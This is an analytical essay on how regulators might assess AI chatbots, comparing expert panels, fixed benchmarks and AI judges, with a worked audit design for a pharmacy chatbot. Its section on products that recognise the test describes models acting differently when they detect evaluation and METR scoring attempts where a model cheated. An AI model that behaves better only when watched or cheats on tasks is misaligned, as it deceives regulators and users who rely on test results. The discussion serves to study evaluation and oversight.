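AI regulators face a more basic limit in using this research. Meehl could compare each forecast with what happened, because a prisoner on parole either reoffends or doesn't. Duties not to flatter users or harm the national image have no such outcome to check against, so a formula for them can only reproduce the opinion of whoever wrote it.

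### How much experts disagree

Experts agree much more on some questions about AI than on others. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four people rated chatbots' replies to a user with growing delusions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.76 on how far the chatbot had recognised the problem but only 0.35 on emotional support.

In the first round of rating, agreement was lowest, at 0.17, on an apparently simple yes-or-no question about referrals. One rater answered yes in 38 per cent of cases and another in 6 per cent. A yes-or-no question can still be vague if, for example, nobody has decided whether "talk to someone you trust" counts as a referral.

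A regulator can reduce random disagreement by averaging several ratings. If one rating has reliability r, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For emotional support, r was 0.365, so the average of four ratings had a reliability of 0.70. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which used a different task, averaging a panel's grades also raised reliability, from 0.57 to 0.80.

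*Measurement Without Validity* proposes a minimum agreement of 0.80 where scores decide regulatory compliance. A regulator that applied this minimum to panel averages would need seven raters for emotional support and 42 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, where *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found a reliability of only 0.087. The experts in that study also disagreed systematically, because they followed different clinical approaches. A larger panel would produce a steadier average, but the average would still depend on which approaches its members followed.

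Precise written criteria may improve the reliability of ratings more than extra raters do. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three raters used the same four-level scale to assess suicide risk in online posts, and each pair reached a weighted kappa of about 0.94 to 0.96. They rated only 20 posts together, and this version of kappa gives small disagreements little weight. Still, no pair differed by more than one level on any post.

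### The Nimrod safety case

Experts can also agree and be wrong. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case was supposed to identify such dangers, and *The Nimrod Review*, an independent inquiry, examined why it had not.

The Nimrod safety case had plenty of expert input. According to the inquiry's summary in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems wrote the first two parts and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it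 had flown for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the Nimrod inquiry, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the aircraft's safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session. Forty per cent of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that later proved fatal. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft had helped to write the safety case, and few of them knew it existed.

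A clerk could have rejected this safety case under a simple rule that none be approved with a serious risk still open. But such a rule covers only the risks on the list, and compiling the list requires people who know the machine.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended calling them "risk cases", so that the people writing them look for dangers instead of arguing that the product is safe. He also recommended giving the people who operate the equipment a major role, and criticised auditors for checking the process and not the substance. An auditor of a chatbot could make the same mistake by confirming that the developer had surveyed users but not reading any of the chatbot's replies to them.

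### What benchmarks leave undefined

Fixed tests have unexamined assumptions too. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 22 per cent of the benchmarks had no definition of what they measured, and 48 per cent of the definitions in the rest were contested, as with "harmlessness". About 59 per cent of the benchmarks therefore had no widely accepted definition.

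Only 53 per cent of the benchmark papers reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, and just 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a law adopted an existing benchmark, what that benchmark measures would often still be in dispute. The experts also had trouble agreeing. When two of them reviewed the same paper, their average agreement after correcting for chance was 0.52.

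Safety benchmarks also cover risks unevenly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only for risks their designers already knew about. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of nearly 195,000 benchmark questions that found none testing a model's ability to evade human oversight.

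Most safety benchmarks also report simple pass or fail rates, which conceal how often a problem arises and how serious it is. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate by the frequency of such requests in real conversations. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8 per cent of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those about hate or toxicity. After adjustment for how often people make such requests, the expected numbers of failures per million messages are

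- self-harm: 0.022 × 500 = 11
- hate or toxicity: 0.049 × 1,400 ≈ 69

The second figure is six times the first, although both refusal rates look high. Hateful replies aren't necessarily the more urgent problem, because one bad reply about self-harm may do far more damage. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels.

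### Products that recognise the test

Volkswagen is the best-known of the carmakers that designed vehicles to pass emissions tests. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars used their full emissions controls during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

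AI developers can also exploit known tests. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, as saying that the company's results for Llama 4 were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. It also reports that OpenAI funded a mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and that this funding was not made public until OpenAI announced a model that did well on the benchmark. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the questions.

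With language models, the developer may not even intend to cheat. Developers and outside evaluators have found that recent models sometimes recognise an evaluation and behave differently as a result. Suppose a chatbot misleads people in 5 per cent of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of the test conversations, it will mislead in only 1 per cent of the whole test, and a regulator that allows up to 2 per cent will approve it.

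A chatbot may also recognise that it is being tested when experts interview it, if their questions sound like an examination. Experts who become suspicious can change their approach partway through, which a fixed test does not allow. With either method, the chatbot is less likely to recognise the test if the assessment uses a random sample of real conversations, because the chatbot answered them before they were selected.

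### Judgement inside a score

A numerical result can depend on a decision that looks like a technical detail. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting those attempts as successes raises the estimate. METR did not consider the figures robust.

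If a law imposed extra safeguards on models with a time horizon above 48 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would depend only on whether cheating was counted as failure. Either choice can be reasonable. Someone who wants to know how much honest work the model can do should count cheating as failure, but someone worried about what it can achieve by any means may not want to. The drafter therefore has to state the law's purpose before anyone can score the test.

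*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) shows that expert reviews involve similar choices. Three co-authors independently rated the validity of 19 studies, settled differences by majority vote, and then combined the ratings by fixed rules. They concluded that the evidence made situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring changed the verdict to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

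This matters for testing because a model needs some awareness of its circumstances to recognise an evaluation. The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about newer ones. But Uuk and colleagues published the alternative verdicts, and regulators could require them for any score close to a legal limit.

### AI judges as a third option

An AI judge can assess free-form answers, as an expert does, at a cost closer to that of a fixed test. How often it agrees with people depends on the question. AI judges matched human labels in 86 per cent of a sample of MASK examples, which mainly involve comparing factual claims. On difficult cases of manipulation, one judge's agreement with experts was little better than chance.

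Comparisons between raters in 2026 show a similar pattern. For *Measurement Without Validity*, the author and three AI models from different companies examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents. Their agreement was 0.83 on whether a paper reported a chance-corrected measure of agreement. They differed more on whether papers used a suitable measure, and the share they found deficient ranged from 61 to 84 per cent.

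In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two AI judges scored 26 answers about research papers on four criteria. They agreed most on the most concrete criterion and least on the most holistic one. On one criterion, they essentially did not agree about which answers were better. The sample is small, but the result suggests that replacing experts with AI judges does not make a vague criterion clear.

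AI judges also have biases that a larger sample will not remove. Researchers have found that these judges can favour longer answers, the answer shown first and answers that resemble their own. *Measurement Without Validity* adds that their errors vary between dialects, so a judge could be less reliable for some groups of users.

The scoring method may affect results more than the subject of the test does. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks marked by AI judges tended to rank models similarly, even when they were supposed to measure different things. In one analysis, using AI judges on both benchmarks predicted similar rankings, but testing the same concept did not. The AI-judged benchmarks also all required free-form answers, so the judges may not be the only cause. A regulator should still be cautious if a model passes several tests marked by the same AI judge.

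Finally, a developer that knows which AI judge will be used can train a model to win its approval, much as training on human feedback has taught models to convince hurried evaluators. Using several judges from different companies makes this harder. The regulator still has to compare their verdicts with those of people, because different AI judges may miss the same problems.

### Cost, speed and the right to object

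A fixed test is expensive to design but cheap to repeat. Suppose designing one costs €300,000 and each use €2,000, while an expert assessment costs €40,000 each time. The test becomes cheaper in total at the eighth use (300,000 / 38,000 ≈ 7.9). If developers learned to beat it after five uses, the regulator would have spent less on experts.

Fixed tests are also faster. An AI judge can score thousands of replies overnight, while a trial of emotional dependence takes weeks. If a company updates its chatbot every month, a regulator could require a fixed test for each update and an expert assessment once a year or after a major change.

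Which method is easier to challenge depends on the case. A company that fails a fixed test can repeat it and look for mistakes in the answer key, but it cannot argue that an answer was harmless if the rules count it as a breach. An operator in New York might lose a challenge over the child's allergy warning for this reason. An expert could accept the operator's explanation, but might reject it for reasons that another expert would dispute. Experts should therefore give written reasons, and the company should be able to appeal to a different panel.

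The right to object can conflict with protection against gaming. A secret test is harder to prepare for, but a company cannot point out a mistake in a question it has never seen. One solution is to publish the criteria in advance and the questions after each round, then write new questions for the next.

### A combined design for "does not mislead"

People are better at noticing faults than at weighing them consistently, so a regulator can divide the work between experts and a fixed test. Experts write the criteria, the test applies them to many cases, and experts review the disputed cases and a random sample of the rest.

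Suppose an online pharmacy's chatbot sends a million replies a month. The regulator decides that a reply is misleading if it would give at least 10 in every 100 reasonable customers a false belief about a product's effects, safety or price. No more than 3 per cent of replies may mislead. Both numbers are policy choices that no test can make for the regulator. The assessment then has four steps:

1. **Writing the criteria.** A pharmacist, a consumer lawyer and a survey researcher read 500 real replies and list recurring faults, such as wrong facts, missing warnings and trial results without the comparison group.
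2. **Testing doubtful criteria on people.** The experts disagree about the phrase "supports restful sleep". In a survey of 400 customers, 12 per cent of those who read it form a false belief, compared with 10 per cent of those who read a version without it. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 6. That is below the threshold of 10, so the phrase comes off the list.
3. **Applying the criteria.** An AI judge checks a random sample of 20,000 replies and flags 700 of them, or 3.5 per cent.
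4. **Checking the judge.** Experts review 350 of the flagged replies and 2,000 of the others, without knowing which are which. Two experts read each reply, and a third decides if they disagree. They find that 210 of the flagged replies and 4 of the others are misleading.

The regulator can now correct the AI judge's count:

- misleading replies among those flagged: 700 × 210 / 350 = 420
- misleading replies among the others: 19,300 × 4 / 2,000 ≈ 39
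- estimated rate: (420 + 39) / 20,000 ≈ 2.3%

The margin of error is roughly 0.4 percentage points, so the chatbot passes. It would have failed if the regulator had relied on the AI judge alone.

The correction can also work against the company. If the experts had found 20 misleading replies among the 2,000 that the judge had not flagged, the estimate would have risen to about 3.1 per cent. The limit would then fall within the margin of error, and the regulator would need to review more replies before deciding.

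At two minutes per reply, the two experts spend about 157 hours in total on the review. Reading all 20,000 replies would take them more than 1,300 hours. The surveys are probably a large part of the cost, but the regulator can reuse the results for other pharmacies whose chatbots have the same faults.

If the pharmacy fails, it can challenge individual replies before a new panel. Each flagged reply in the experts' sample represents two in the full sample, so a successful challenge lowers the estimate by 0.01 percentage points. Each unflagged reply represents nearly ten, so a successful challenge lowers it by about 0.05 points. The panel should therefore examine challenges to unflagged replies more carefully.

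The pharmacy could still remove damaging conversations from its records before the regulator draws the sample. Inspectors can detect this by opening ordinary customer accounts and later checking whether their conversations appear in the records. The regulator also needs a separate rule for severe errors, because a wrong pack size and a missing warning about a dangerous drug interaction count equally towards the 3 per cent limit. For example, it could require the pharmacy to correct within two days any fault that might seriously injure someone, even if the overall rate is well below the limit.
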